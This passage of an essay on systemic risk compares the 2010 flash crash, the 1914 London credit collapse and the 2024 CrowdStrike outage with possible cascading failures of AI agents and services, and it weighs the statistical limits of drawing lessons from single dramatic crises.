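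The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a closer match for agents that refuse to deal. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, it started when a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The group used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading increased.

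Fast traders normally buy from such a seller and resell soon after. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. Offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000, and the price dropped by more than 5 per cent within minutes. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

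By then the trouble had reached individual shares. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes interviews that Berman and other officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, held with traders. Many had withdrawn because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of faulty data. Shares in Procter & Gamble were at one point down 23 per cent, and a minute later they were down 36 per cent. Berman was struck that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million for the shares when they were down 23 per cent.

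Like the bankers of 1914, these traders chose not to deal, even though their computers were working. They came back quickly because the companies were worth as much as they had been at midday. By 3:08 p.m. the futures price was nearly back to its earlier level and most shares were trading normally.

Berman also thought the traders had made things worse by pausing at different times and in different ways. The stock exchanges of July 1914 had done similar damage by closing one after another. After the flash crash, the regulator approved a trial in which every American exchange would pause trading in a share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A common rule like this may work better for halting AI agents than leaving each company to stop its own.

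On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent out an ordinary update with new instructions for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the instructions could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier instructions had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software had never tried to read it. One of the new instructions required a particular value, so the software tried to read an item that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

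CrowdStrike had sent out four earlier sets of instructions of the same type without trouble, and its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists this record among the reasons the company trusted the new ones. It released them to customers without trying them on a small group first. CrowdStrike sent out the faulty version at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that run critical services.

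CrowdStrike had a safe version within 78 minutes, but a machine that kept crashing could not simply download it. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the remedy as starting each machine in a restricted mode and deleting a file. If that took 15 minutes a machine, fixing 8.5 million machines would take more than 2 million hours of work. Some organisations could automate part of the work, and by 29 July the number of machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99 per cent of its level before the update.

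The CrowdStrike outage is probably the best precedent for a bad update to software shared by many AI services. It also weakens the argument about restoring software from a copy, because a correct copy was available almost immediately and the repair still took days. Most hosted AI models should recover faster, since the provider controls the machines and can replace the model centrally. An AI agent installed on millions of customers' own computers would be much more like CrowdStrike's software.

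None of the three events left foreign debts on the scale London faced in August 1914. The 1914 case is therefore most useful for failures in which agents or their owners owe one another money, or in which the cause continues after the first shock.

### One dramatic case

People study July 1914 because the system collapsed, which makes it a poor guide to how often such systems collapse. London's lenders also recalled money from abroad in 1890 and 1907, but trade credit kept flowing. In those years, too, the discount houses depended on short loans and foreign merchants depended on London for sterling, so these weaknesses alone cannot explain why only 1914 ended in a general stoppage.

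One of those three episodes ended in collapse, but the other two, 1890 and 1907, are themselves famous as crises. If lenders had also recalled money from abroad on 20 occasions that nobody wrote about, the rate of collapse would be one in 23. The comparison lacks a count of such false alarms, which Rey also asked for when she criticised Ferguson's work on bond prices.

A well-documented crisis offers many features to compare. If a writer compares 20 of them with AI, and each has a 30 per cent chance of matching by accident, about six will match even if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. A longer list of similarities does not make the comparison much stronger unless the writer also counts the mismatches. It would be more convincing to choose a mechanism first, such as lenders recalling short-term loans, and then check whether it caused trouble in cases whose outcome the writer did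 not already know.

The 1914 collapse disproves the claim that a market must be safe just because its members are easy to replace. But a single collapse cannot show how likely the next one is, or which of several causes was necessary. War, short loans, lost insurance and closed stock exchanges all arrived within about a week, and there is no similar crisis in which only one of them was missing.

The blackout, the flash crash and the CrowdStrike update have the same weakness. Investigators wrote long reports on them because they were disasters, and CrowdStrike's four harmless releases drew attention only after the fifth caused an outage.

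Researchers who study AI outages have one advantage over historians of 1914, because providers record dozens of smaller failures every month. They could track all of these failures and count how many spread to another provider. But even if none of 100 outages spread, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, since the chance of seeing no cases at that rate is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5 per cent. Nearly all of these outages would also have ended within a day, so they would provide little evidence about one that lasted for weeks.
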